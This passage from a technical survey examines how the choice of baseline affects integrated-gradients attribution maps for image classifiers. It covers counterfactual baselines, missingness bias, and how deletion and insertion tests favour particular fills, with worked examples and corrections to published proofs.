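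The results compare FRInGe with ten other attribution methods on six ImageNet networks. FRInGe did best on a test that restores pixels in order of attribution and checks whether the size of the attributions matches the gain in confidence, with the highest average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.577 for Blur IG and 0.443 for IG. On the ordinary version of the test, which considers only pixel order, Blur IG led with 0.563, and FRInGe scored 0.492. The test starts from a blurred image, which may favour Blur IG. FRInGe was more sensitive than IG to small changes in the photograph on four of the six networks. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the uniform reference, because FRInGe also changes the path and adds smoothing.

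### Semantic missingness

The methods so far use the network to determine what counts as empty, whereas Geiger and colleagues start from what a doctor would regard as the absence of a disease. Their semantic missingness, introduced earlier, requires a near-neutral score for the class, a plausible image and a small distance from the input.

Together, the conditions describe a counterfactual image, which shows the same patient without the disease. An adversarial image can also meet conditions 1 and 3, so condition 2, plausibility, is needed to rule out adversarial baselines. No formula can test plausibility, so in practice a generative model trained to produce realistic images has to enforce it.

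The argument for such a baseline turns colour blindness into an advantage. If the counterfactual matches the input everywhere except in the diseased area, the difference $x_i - x'_i$ is zero elsewhere, and IG must place all the attribution inside that area. Geiger and colleagues also prove that an imperfect counterfactual $b$ gives a map close to that of the perfect one, $x^{*}$:

$$\big\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x; b) - \mathrm{IG}(x; x^{*}) \big\rVert \le \Big(\tfrac{L}{2}\lVert x - x^{*}\rVert + G\Big)\, \lVert b - x^{*}\rVert ,$$

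where $G$ is the largest size of any gradient entry along the paths and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound guarantees stability, but the proof takes the map from the perfect counterfactual as the ideal. Someone who wants to know everything the network relies on may not accept that ideal.

In the four-pixel example, the two dark pixels are the object, and a generative model might replace them with bright background, giving the baseline $(0.9,\ 0.95,\ 0.9,\ 1)$. This baseline scores 0.05, close to neutral, and the attribution map is $(0.9,\ 0.75,\ 0,\ 0)$. The classifier gives the two background pixels weights of the same size as the object's, but their attributions are zero because they did not change. The map correctly explains how the score would fall if the object disappeared, but it leaves out the contribution of the unchanged background.

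Geiger and colleagues generate counterfactuals in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder to compress the scan into a short code, shifts the code towards "healthy" using the classifier's gradients, and decodes the result into an image. The second uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It adds some noise to the scan, then removes it with the model set to produce healthy images. The second method doesn't use the classifier under study, so it avoids the objection that the classifier helps to create the baseline used to explain it.

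They tested both on pressure recordings from the oesophagus, chest X-rays and brain MRI scans, all with the diseased areas marked. The table gives the share of attribution that fell outside the marked areas, so lower is better.

| IG baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Ones | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Blur | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Uniform noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
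| 50 training images | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| 50 healthy training images | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual, autoencoder | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| Counterfactual, diffusion | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The two counterfactual baselines do best overall, although blur ranks between them on chest X-rays. Healthy images of other patients hardly improve on a random sample of training images, which suggests that keeping the same patient matters. The gains are still modest in absolute terms, since at least 60% of the attribution falls outside the marked area in every case.

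An attribution map can agree with a doctor's markings even if the network also used other information. Geiger and colleagues say that their classifiers may use information outside the marked areas, and their ablation tests could not determine whether they do. A better-controlled experiment added tumour-shaped objects to half of a set of healthy brain scans, so the exact counterfactual, the original scan, was known. The maps matched the object's location best when the baseline was the original scan, less well with generated counterfactuals, and worst with zeros. This supports the claim that closer counterfactuals localise better, at least when the evidence is a single added object.

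### Dependence on a second model

The usefulness of a counterfactual baseline depends on the quality of the model that generates it. Geiger and colleagues also tried using the difference between the scan and its counterfactual as an explanation. On chest X-rays, 97% of that difference fell outside the diseased area for both generators, so the generated images were far from the perfect counterfactual in the proof. IG reduced the figure to 85% and 88% because it multiplies each difference by the network's average gradient, which gives little attribution to changes that barely affect the network's output. IG cannot remove a generator's mistakes when they do affect the output.

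Their comparison also included IG², which creates its counterfactual through iterative gradient steps, without a generative model to keep the image plausible. On brain MRI, it placed 91% of the attribution outside the marked area, worse than the 65% for the zeros baseline. The two methods also follow different paths, so the baseline may not explain the whole gap, but the result is consistent with the concern about unconstrained searches.

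Generating a counterfactual baseline also adds computing time and requires a definite alternative to the original image. For an image of a diseased chest, "the same chest without the disease" is clear enough. For a photograph of a goldfinch, there are several alternatives, including an empty branch and a sparrow on the same branch. With the empty branch as the baseline, the map would explain why the network detects a bird at all, while with the sparrow it would explain why the network classifies the bird as a goldfinch.

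### Inpainting and the husky

Inpainting removes part of an image and uses a generative model to fill the gap based on what remains. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, by Chang and colleagues (2019), introduced inpainting to attribution with FIDO-CA, the masking method mentioned earlier. Inpainting approximates the conditional missingness described in the previous section, and the filled-in image usually looks far more natural than one with a grey patch.

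Inpainting suits masking methods better than IG because someone has to choose which part of the image to remove. If a user removes the goldfinch and uses the inpainted image as the baseline, every pixel outside the removed region keeps its value and gets zero attribution, so the user has already limited where IG can assign attribution. The diffusion method of Geiger and colleagues avoids this by adding noise to the whole scan, so any part of it can change.

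Picard and colleagues raise a deeper objection, using the well-known example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. An accurate attribution map ranks the snow highest, so an ablation test removes it first. The rest of the image still shows a dog in a winter landscape, so the generative model fills the gap with snow again and the classifier's score does not fall. When the test later removes the dog, the model fills that space with snow too, which adds evidence for the husky class. The accurate map gets a bad result because the generative model fills the gaps realistically.

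The effect also occurs in the previous section's example, where two pixels are equal and the network uses only the first. If a test removes pixel 1 from the input $(1,\ 1)$, an inpainting model restores its correct value from pixel 2. The score stays at 1, so the only pixel the network uses appears not to matter.

Picard and colleagues show a related failure with a diffusion model. One attribution method selected pixels for removal at random, and another selected them in a more structured pattern. The diffusion model restored essentially the same content in both cases, so both methods got the same score, which measured how well the diffusion model could reconstruct the photograph.

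IG would give the snow almost no attribution if the baseline showed the same snow without the dog. The problem would be detectable from the classifier's score for the baseline, which would still be high, so the attributions would add up to roughly zero. Condition 1 of semantic missingness rules out such a baseline. An autoencoder guided by the classifier would have to change the snow to lower the score, provided it can produce a husky on grass. A diffusion model guided only by class labels would change the snow only if snow also separates the classes in its own training data.

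The proposals leave different objections open:

| Baseline | Protection against adversarial images | Needs a second model | Can evidence for the class remain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | None in the objective | No | Yes, if evidence for other classes balances it |
| Closest boundary point | Search limited to mixtures of real images | No | Yes, balanced by the other class |
| Zero activations | Wave strengths of an average photograph | No | Not if the optimisation succeeds |
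| FRInGe | Smoothness terms and small steps | No | Yes, if evidence for other classes balances it |
| Counterfactual guided by the classifier | Generative model | Yes | Only if the generator cannot remove it |
| Counterfactual guided by class labels | Generative model | Yes | Yes, if the network uses something that the generator leaves alone |
| Inpainting | Generative model | Yes | Yes, as with the snow |

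## What networks output when shown each baseline

A network produces an output for any image, including a blank one, so anyone can measure whether a baseline is neutral for that network. In measurements so far, many images that look blank to people are not neutral for a network, and removing more information from an image usually makes it less like the training data.

### Three measurements

The simplest check is to run the network on the baseline alone. A user can look at the score for the relevant class, $f(x')$, or at the entropy of the class probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. Tan plotted this entropy for single-colour images with four MNIST networks. For two of them, the entropy peaked close to an input of zero, which is a dark grey of 13% brightness after Tan's preprocessing. For the other two, it peaked well away from zero. Tan had deliberately shifted the inputs of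 one of these, but the other was an ordinary convolutional network with a more complex architecture. An array of zeros is therefore a neutral baseline for only some networks.

Balanced evidence for different classes also gives high entropy, so a second test measures how much class information remains in the image. Picard and colleagues use the size of the logits for this, reasoning that informative content raises some of them.

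The third measurement is the distance from the training data. Picard and colleagues compute it in the network's own features rather than in pixels. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations in the penultimate layer, the distance of a baseline is

$$d(x') = \min_j \lVert a(x') - a(x_j) \rVert ,$$

where $x_j$ runs over the training images. A large distance means that no training image produced similar activations, so training did little to determine what the network outputs there.

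Baselines that are equally far from the training images in features can be at different distances from them in pixels. The four-pixel model has only one feature, its score, and its three training images score 1.6, −1.0 and 0.3. Black, mid-grey and white all score 0, so each is 0.3 away from the nearest training image in that feature. In pixels, mid-grey is also 0.3 away from the nearest training image, but black is 1.0 away and white 1.1.

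### Eleven fills on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues used two ImageNet classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet50V2 and a vision transformer. For more than 20,000 attribution maps, they replaced pixels with a fill in order of attribution. They tracked the logits and the distance along the way and at the end, when only the fill remained. Their eleven fills fall into four families:

| Family | Fills | What they keep from the photograph |
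|---|---|---|
| Noise | Uniform noise, Gaussian noise | Nothing |
| Single value | Zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean colour, its median colour | Nothing |
| Local | The photograph's mean colour, its pixels shuffled everywhere, its pixels shuffled within small areas | Its average colour, all its colours, or its colours and rough layout |
| Spectral | Wave strengths shuffled, wave phases shuffled | The positions of the waves, or the balance of coarse and fine detail |

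No existing fill did well on both measures. Fills that removed more information also moved the image farther from the training data. The image that Picard and colleagues optimise to produce zero activations gave a better trade-off. It removes a lot of information partly because the optimisation shrinks the same activations from which the network computes its logits. Its smaller distance from the training data is better evidence in its favour, because the objective doesn't directly include that distance.

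### Why removal costs distance

Part of the trade-off follows from the structure of a classifier. The last layer computes the logits as $F(x) = V a(x) + b$, so for a baseline $x'$ and any training image $x_j$,

$$\lVert F(x') - F(x_j) \rVert \le \lVert V \rVert\, \lVert a(x') - a(x_j) \rVert ,$$

where $\lVert V \rVert$ is the most by which the last layer can stretch a vector. A good classifier gives nearly every training image one logit well above the rest. An image with equal logits therefore has different logits from almost every training image, and by the inequality its activations must differ too.

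For example, suppose a network uses its two activations directly as its two logits, and its training images have activations $(10, 0)$ and $(0, 10)$.

| Activations of the baseline | Class information | Distance to nearest training image |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | Strong evidence for one class | 1 |
| (5, 5) | Equal evidence for both | 7.1 |
| (0, 0) | None | 10 |
| (30, 0) | Very strong evidence for one class | 20 |

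No image with equal logits can be closer to the training data than 7.1, and removing all the evidence raises the distance to 10. But a baseline far from the training data can still get a confident prediction, as the last row shows.

The inequality sets only a minimum distance. Ordinary fills can be much farther away than that, which leaves room for the improvement that Picard and colleagues report. The inequality also applies only to raw activations, so it doesn't hold for nearest-neighbour scores that first rescale every activation vector to length 1.

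Nearly every ImageNet photograph shows an object from one of the classes, so a baseline probably can't be both empty and typical of ImageNet. This trade-off might not arise for a network trained on many empty scenes labeled as their own class.

### Confident predictions on pure fill

Picard and colleagues argue that an image made only of fill should give nearly equal logits for every class. They tested this on ResNet50V2 with such images for eight of the fills. Their main text reports confident predictions for most of them, although the appendix reports this only for "some". Softmax gives a confident prediction only when the logits differ substantially. If the other 999 classes have equal logits, a class needs a logit 9.1 higher than theirs to reach a probability of 90%.

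This result applies directly to integrated gradients (IG), because an image made entirely of fill can also be a baseline. The measurements from partly filled images apply less well, because IG never puts fill next to untouched pixels. The eleven fills do not include blur or other photographs from the training set, so the study does not show where those baselines fall on the trade-off.

Suppose a network assigns a noise baseline a 90% probability for "jigsaw puzzle". For a goldfinch photograph, $f(x')$ is then at most 0.1, so the baseline comes close to meeting the near-zero condition of 2017. But for a jigsaw puzzle photograph with a probability of 95%, the attributions add up to only 0.05. At most nine classes can have a probability above 10%, so with 1,000 classes almost any baseline meets the near-zero condition for almost every class.

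Passing the test does not make the goldfinch map free of the jigsaw puzzle. If $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ its probability, the gradient of the goldfinch probability $p_g$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_g}{\partial x_i} = p_g\left(\frac{\partial z_g}{\partial x_i} - \sum_c p_c\,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right).$$

At the point on the path where goldfinch and jigsaw puzzle each have a probability of 50%, the gradient of the goldfinch probability is a quarter of the difference between the two logits' gradients. A pixel that lowers the jigsaw logit then gets as much credit as one that raises the goldfinch logit by the same amount. Even though the photograph contains no jigsaw puzzle, some of the map therefore shows how it differs from one.

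### Blacked-out patches

Masking methods replace part of a photograph with a fill, which can itself push the network towards a particular class. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They divided 10,000 ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of the patches. With half the patches blacked out, a ResNet-50's predictions had shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton".

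The order of removal made little difference to this shift. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least salient patches first, so the loss of the object cannot explain the shift. They also measured how closely each new prediction was related to the original in WordNet. When they masked a quarter of the image, the new predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph.

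A picture full of black squares looks like a crossword puzzle, so the mask's pattern probably contributes as much to the shift towards that class as its colour does. Consistent with this, the bias was similar when the fill was the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel, and it was smaller for very large patches, which form less of a grid. An all-black baseline has no grid, and neither do IG's blends of it with a photograph, so the shift towards crossword puzzles is not evidence against a black baseline for IG. The colour may still cause other problems.

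Blur reduced the bias without removing it, but Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell what many fully blurred photographs showed. They set $\sigma$ to 10 pixels but cut the kernel off at 21 pixels across, which reduces its effective width to about 5.6, far less than the 14 that Brocki and Chung needed to bring a ResNet-50's accuracy to zero. Blur therefore introduced less bias but also removed less of the image's information, the same trade-off that Picard and colleagues found for other fills.

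The bias also makes explanations depend on the fill. Jain and colleagues ran the masking method LIME with eight different fill colours. On the ResNet, the regions that LIME ranked highest overlapped between colours hardly more than randomly chosen regions would.

### Dropping patches in a transformer

Jain and colleagues compared the ResNet with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, and dropped image patches from the transformer's input instead of blacking them out. The transformer's predictions remained spread over the classes, and its prediction for an image often stayed the same after large parts were removed. With parts of a flatworm photograph missing, the ResNet predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", while the transformer predicted "flatworm" or "sea slug".

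The difference comes from how the two networks combine information. A convolutional filter slides across the black area and responds to its border as it would to any other edge. A transformer instead updates each token with a weighted average over all tokens. If $s_{ij}$ measures how relevant token $j$ is to token $i$, and $S$ is the set of tokens that remain, the weights are

$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \in S} e^{s_{ik}}} .$$

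Dropping a token leaves it out of the attention sum without adding a black square or border to the image, and the remaining attention weights still add up to 1. The other tokens keep their position codes, so the network still has information about where each patch belongs.

Dropping tokens explains only part of the transformer's advantage. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches instead, the transformer showed more bias than when they dropped them, but still much less than the ResNet. They also removed people from 21,634 photographs. Blacking out the people changed the ResNet's predictions about other objects more than dropping the same regions changed the transformer's.

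Convolutional networks can also learn or be adapted to ignore missing regions. In *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Balasubramanian (2023) masks and pads the input of every layer so that the network focuses on the visible regions. A ResNet-50 with this change stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of its input patches missing. Unlike patch dropping, the method also works on single pixels.

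### Training with missing patches

Jain and colleagues also retrained both networks with half the patches missing. This made the ResNet much more stable and hardly changed the transformer, so they conclude that transformers do not need such training. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), who also remove patches from the transformer's attention, however, find in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* that training with random masking is important for the transformer to handle partial images properly.

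The two conclusions may differ because Jain and colleagues mostly checked whether the top class changed, while Covert, Kim and Lee compared all the class probabilities with those for the full image. If the top class's probability falls from 95% to 55%, the top class stays the same but the probabilities change a lot. Attribution methods explain scores, so the second, stricter test is more relevant to them. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* says that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias at all, which is a stronger claim than either experiment supports.

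Covert, Kim and Lee's solution is to fine-tune a copy of the network, $g$, until its predictions on partial images match the original network's predictions on full images as closely as possible. The best possible copy outputs

$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $x_S$ stands for the visible patches. This is the conditional missingness described earlier. With no patches visible, the copy outputs the network's average prediction, so an empty image gets a definite meaning that a black image lacks in ordinary training. The drawback is that any map made with the copy explains the copy, and inherits the tendency of conditional missingness to credit pixels that the original network ignores.

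Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found missingness bias in transformers too, using three kinds of medical image. With black patches over parts of a brain scan, the network tended to answer "healthy" even when the tumour remained visible. They measured the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class on masked and on complete images:

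$$\mathrm{Bias} = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c},$$

where $p_c$ is the share of complete images with prediction $c$ and $q_c$ the share of masked ones. On one of the three datasets, the bias was 0.170 with black patches, 0.097 with patches of the mean colour and 0.150 when the transformer masked its attention instead. Patch dropping therefore helps less in some settings than the ImageNet results suggest.

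This measure also penalises some reasonable behaviour. If 60% of complete images are classified as "healthy", the best guess for a scan with every patch missing is always "healthy", yet this gives a bias of $\log(1/0.6) \approx 0.51$. The scans with a visible tumour are better evidence of a real distortion, because they still contain the information needed to identify it.

Sridhar and colleagues reduced the bias by multiplying the logits by a matrix and adding a constant to each, with the matrix and constants fitted on masked images. This lowered the bias from 0.170 to 0.009 on the same dataset. The success of such a small change suggests that much of the distortion is a systematic shift in the outputs rather than a loss of evidence inside the network. The correction has six parameters for two classes but about a million for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, where overfitting becomes a risk.

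### Does the baseline's score have to be near zero?

These measurements assume that a neutral output is desirable. Sundararajan and colleagues also assumed this when they recommended a baseline with a score near zero. Cui and Fan reject that condition. They argue that the input alone should determine the baseline, that any image can serve as one, and that the output at that image is simply the reference for the output being explained.

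Their main case is DETR, an object detector that outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around each object. They argue that the near-zero condition seemed to work because researchers mostly applied IG to classifiers, where the softmax pushes most class probabilities towards zero. Box coordinates do not pass through a softmax, and no coordinate means "no object". A left edge at 0, for example, means the box touches the left side of the image. A baseline chosen to produce that output might therefore show an object at the left side, which would break the other 2017 condition, that the baseline should contain no signal.

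Completeness holds for every baseline, so Cui and Fan are right that the map remains valid. If the network predicts a left edge at pixel 200 for a black image and at pixel 50 for a photograph of a cat, the attributions add up to −150. They explain why the edge moved 150 pixels to the left, but not why it is at pixel 50. Cui and Fan print the difference between the two outputs below each map so that readers don't mistake the map for an explanation of the edge's position.

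When the network's score for the baseline is near zero, the attribution map accounts for nearly all of $f(x)$, so a user who reads it as an explanation of the whole score is not misled. Otherwise, the map accounts for the difference between the image's score and the baseline's, and a user who sees only the heatmap cannot tell how large that difference is.

A baseline score of 0 means little when the score is a logit. Adding 10 to every logit changes neither the class probabilities nor the attributions, but it changes the baseline score from 0 to 10. Only differences between logits can show whether a baseline is neutral.

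For probabilities, the condition can conflict with neutrality when there are only two classes. The table shows three possible baselines for a scan that a network gives a 95% probability of showing a tumour.

| Network's output for the baseline | $f(x')$ | Sum of the attributions | What the map explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident of "healthy" | 0.01 | 0.94 | Why the answer is "tumour" rather than "healthy" |
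| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.45 | Why the network is not undecided |
| Confident of "tumour" | 0.90 | 0.05 | Why it is slightly more confident than for the baseline |

The network classifies the baseline that meets the near-zero condition as healthy with high confidence, while the neutral baseline leaves more than half of the score unexplained. Both are valid choices, but they suit different questions. If any baseline output is accepted, as with the last baseline, the map can contain large positive and negative attributions that nearly cancel but look like strong evidence in a heatmap.

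Cui and Fan also give users less help in choosing a baseline. They judge maps by how closely the attributions add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the image and the baseline, a test that any baseline can pass with enough steps. For explaining a single image they recommend black, arguing that pixel values have an implicit zero for both people and models. This is doubtful for networks because the colour that zero represents depends on the preprocessing. The outputs on blank images also show that a network may have learned to associate a plain colour or a noise pattern with a class.

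## Ablation tests and why their rankings conflict

A neutral output shows that a baseline is a reasonable starting point, but not that the attribution map computed from it is right. Most researchers test the map itself with an ablation test, which replaces the pixels the map ranks highest with a fill. If the network relies on those pixels, its score should drop quickly. But choosing a fill means deciding what a missing pixel looks like, and each baseline already assumes a different answer to that question.

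### Deletion and insertion

In a deletion test, the user replaces pixels with the fill one after another, highest-ranked first, and runs the network after each replacement. For an image with $d$ pixels, let $x^{(k)}$ be the image after $k$ replacements. The deletion score is the average

$$\mathrm{Del} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big),$$

which is the area under the curve of the score against the share of pixels removed. Lower is better. An insertion test starts from an image made only of fill and restores the original pixels in the same order, so higher is better. With tens of thousands of pixels, users work in batches.

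Restoring the $k$ highest-ranked pixels gives the same image as removing all the others, so *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) treats insertion as deletion with the lowest-ranked pixels removed first. Still, deletion tests whether the top pixels are necessary, while insertion tests whether they are sufficient. For example, if the score is $\max(x_1, x_2)$, both pixels are 1 and the fill is black, restoring either pixel brings back the whole score, but removing either one changes nothing.

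When Kim and colleagues tested attribution methods on pet photographs with ResNet-18, a different method ranked first on each metric. Their own method, Spectral IG, had the best insertion score (0.624). SAMP, which searches for a path that concentrates the attribution on few pixels, had the best deletion score (0.066). Blur IG had the largest gap between insertion and deletion (0.546).

The fill also varies from paper to paper. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) uses random values from a standard normal distribution. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) runs both tests twice, with black and with a blurred copy, and averages the results. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) uses the published code for RISE, which starts insertion from a blurred copy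 but deletes without blur. In that paper, blurring the attribution map improved its insertion score and worsened its deletion score. A user could therefore improve either score by changing how much they smooth the map, without changing the network.

### The comparison of 2020

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* ran one of the first side-by-side tests of IG baselines on images. It used 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly and computed each map with 500 samples. The Gaussian baseline had a $\sigma$ of 1, and a random ranking of the pixels served as a control.

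The article's top-k test replaced a growing share of the highest-ranked pixels with either a mean value or a blurred copy of the image. The article then plotted the logit of the correct class as a fraction of its original value. Logits have no fixed zero, so the fraction means little, but this does not affect the ranking of baselines on any one photograph.

Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines with both fills. The blurred baseline did as well as these two when the fill was also blurred. The article pointed out this match between baseline and fill. It raised the question of whether uniform noise would do better with a noise fill, and training images with a fill taken from another photograph, but left both experiments to others.

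Neighbouring pixels are so similar that removing them one at a time takes away little information. A second test therefore replaced a box of pixels around each map's centre of mass. All the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. A random map's centre of mass is near the middle of the picture, where photographers usually put the object, so this test could hardly separate good maps from bad ones.

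Even the top-k results depend on the number of samples, because baseline distributions converge more slowly than a black baseline and the article used the same number for both. It also tried only one $\sigma$ each for the blurred and Gaussian baselines. Its results are best read as an early indication, on one network, that the choice of baseline affects the score.

### Newer figures for plain IG

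In May 2026, Kim and colleagues published a small table that shows how much the choice matters. They tested three methods on ResNet-18 with 500 ImageNet photographs, using the same three baselines for each method. One of the methods, Guided IG, builds its path by moving the pixels with the smallest gradients first.

| Method | Black | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
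| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The numbers are DiffID scores, a measure that Kim and colleagues take from Yang and colleagues. DiffID is the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison of ten methods on the same network and dataset, IG with a black baseline comes eighth, with 0.159. A score of 0.304 would put it third, ahead of Guided IG and SAMP. This comparison is approximate because the two experiments give slightly different figures for the black baseline. Still, a paper that introduces a new path and compares it with black-baseline IG may be reporting a gain that changing the baseline alone would have produced.

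In the table, the best baseline depends on the path. Guided IG does best with the mean colour and Spectral IG with black, so the results do not show that blur is best overall. Kim and colleagues also do not state which fill they used for DiffID. If it was a blurred copy, the result for plain IG may be partly due to the baseline matching the fill.

### Why a fill favours its own baseline

In a linear model, the advantage of a matching baseline is exact. Let $m$ be the fill, with value $m_i$ at pixel $i$. Replacing pixel $i$ lowers the score by its IG attribution with $m$ as the baseline,

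$$c_i = w_i\,(x_i - m_i),$$

whatever else the user has already replaced. If the user removes pixels in the order $u_1, u_2, \dots, u_d$, the first removal lowers all $d$ of the scores that follow, the second lowers $d - 1$ of them, and so on. The scores therefore add up to

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} f\big(x^{(k)}\big) = d\, f(x) - \sum_{j=1}^{d} (d - j + 1)\, c_{u_j}.$$

This total is smallest when the largest $c_i$ has the largest multiplier, so the best order removes pixels from the highest $c_i$ to the lowest. No attribution map can therefore beat IG with the fill as its baseline. This holds for every fill, including one that is clearly a poor way to represent missing pixels.

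In the four-pixel example, the map from a black baseline ranks the pixels 4, 3, 1, 2, and the map from a white baseline ranks them 1, 2, 4, 3. When pixels are removed in the first order and filled with black, the score goes from 1.7 to 0.7, −0.2, −0.2 and 0. The four scores after removal add up to 0.3. In the second order, the scores after each removal are 1.7, 1.9, 0.9 and 0, which add up to 4.5. The table gives these totals for three fills.

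| Fill | Ranking from black baseline | Ranking from white baseline | Lowest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.3 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| Mid-grey | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| White | 4.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Ablation tests that fill pixels with black rank the black baseline far above the white one, and filling with white reverses the result. A grey fill hardly separates these two baselines, but it favours the grey baseline in the same way.

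If the fill is random, the same derivation holds on average, with $m_i$ as the mean of the noise at pixel $i$. A uniform-noise fill then favours the same ranking as a mid-grey fill. This fits the 2020 results, where the training-image and uniform-noise baselines did well with a mean fill. In a linear model, both baselines give nearly the same map as an average-colour baseline. Deep networks are not linear, so a match between baseline and fill need not decide the ranking there, but the blurred baseline did better with a blurred fill, which also suggests that the match matters.

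The same problem has arisen in text classification. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined an attribution method that removes a word by replacing it with suggestions from the language model BERT. The method's original evaluation used a deletion score that also replaced words using BERT. Pham and colleagues found this score biased towards the method and did not accept it as evidence that the method worked.

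A match between the fill and the baseline does not explain every result. Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran top-k tests on five tabular rather than image datasets, using random noise as the fill. The uniform-noise baseline often failed to beat a random one, contrary to the 2020 results. Constant, blurred, Gaussian and training-sample baselines did better, though none was best in every test.

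Haug and colleagues suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it follows the data. Another possible reason follows from the derivation. They rescaled the continuous features to average zero, so noise centred on zero would favour a baseline of zeros or of typical training values. Uniform noise over a feature's full range can average far from zero if the feature has a few extreme values. Neither point explains the Gaussian baseline, whose averaged attributions in a linear model are all zero.

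### Rankings that change with the fill

Picard and colleagues measured this instability in real networks. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and computed the deletion score with different fills. The ranking of the methods changed so much between fills that a researcher could make a favored method look good by choosing the fill. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer, which they tested with nine fills and 6,000 explanations.

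They compared attribution methods, not baselines for IG, but the finding also applies to baselines. An ablation test uses only the order of the pixels, and changing the baseline can change that order as much as changing the method can.

Insertion looked much more reliable. Over 14,000 explanations and eleven fills, the ranking stayed fairly stable for the ResNet50 but moved more for the transformer. Picard and colleagues warn against trusting this stability. They measured how far each partly filled image lay from the training data and found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data.

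The shape of the curves helps to explain the difference. If the score collapses once a tenth of the pixels are gone, nearly all the area under the deletion curve comes from images that are at least 90% intact. In the insertion test, if the score recovers fully once a tenth of the pixels are back, the area builds up evenly from there, and 44% of it comes from images in which more than half the pixels are still fill.

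An insertion ranking can therefore be stable because the task is the same for every fill, which is to bring the image back into distribution quickly. Picard and colleagues argue that insertion favours the methods that do this in the fewest steps. These may not be the methods that find the pixels the network uses on an intact photograph. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion for a related reason. Insertion starts from an arbitrary image, and a map that spreads its attribution widely scores better because it restores more secondary information early. The 80% figure depends on the threshold for "out-of-distribution", but the contrast between the two tests is large.

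Deletion does not become trustworthy by comparison. It keeps the network closer to familiar images, but its ranking depends on the fill.

### Two slips in the linear proofs

Picard and colleagues also argue that the conflict exists in linear models, and they offer proofs of two propositions about the best ranking. The general claim is right, but both proofs need correcting.

The first proposition is that, with a fill of zero, gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE all give the ranking that minimises the deletion score. In its derivation, the paper gives the IG attribution as $\tfrac{1}{2} x_i w_i$. The correct value is $x_i w_i$, because the average gradient of a linear model is $w_i$. The extra half would break completeness, since the attributions would add up to only half the change in score. It doesn't change the ranking, so the proposition still holds, provided that IG also uses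 zero as its baseline.

The second proposition is false as stated. Under its fill, removing a pixel means adding noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to the pixel's value instead of replacing it. The stated best ranking puts the largest weights first, as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. But the noise averages 0.5, so removing pixel $i$ changes the score by $+\tfrac{1}{2} w_i$ on average, which raises the score when $w_i$ is positive. The lowest deletion score therefore comes from removing the pixels with the smallest weights first, the reverse of the stated order.

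On the four pixels, taking the two positive weights first gives average scores of 2.2, 2.7, 2.2 and 1.7, a total of 8.8. Taking the two negative weights first gives 1.2, 0.7, 1.2 and 1.7, a total of 4.8. The gradient's ranking is the worst possible one here. If the noise averaged zero, every order would have the same expected total of 6.8.

The noise fill that Picard and colleagues describe for their experiments replaces the pixel, so the derivation above applies. The best ranking then follows $w_i(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2})$, which is IG with a mid-grey baseline. The best ranking still changes with the fill, so their conclusion holds, but for a different pair of methods.

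### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") in 2019 because ablation creates images unlike those the network was trained on. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* recounts their argument that a falling score might reflect the strangeness of the filled image rather than the loss of informative pixels. ROAR removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trains a new network on the result, and measures its accuracy. Filled images are then no longer unusual for the network, because it was trained on them. The lower its accuracy, the better the attribution method is at finding informative pixels.

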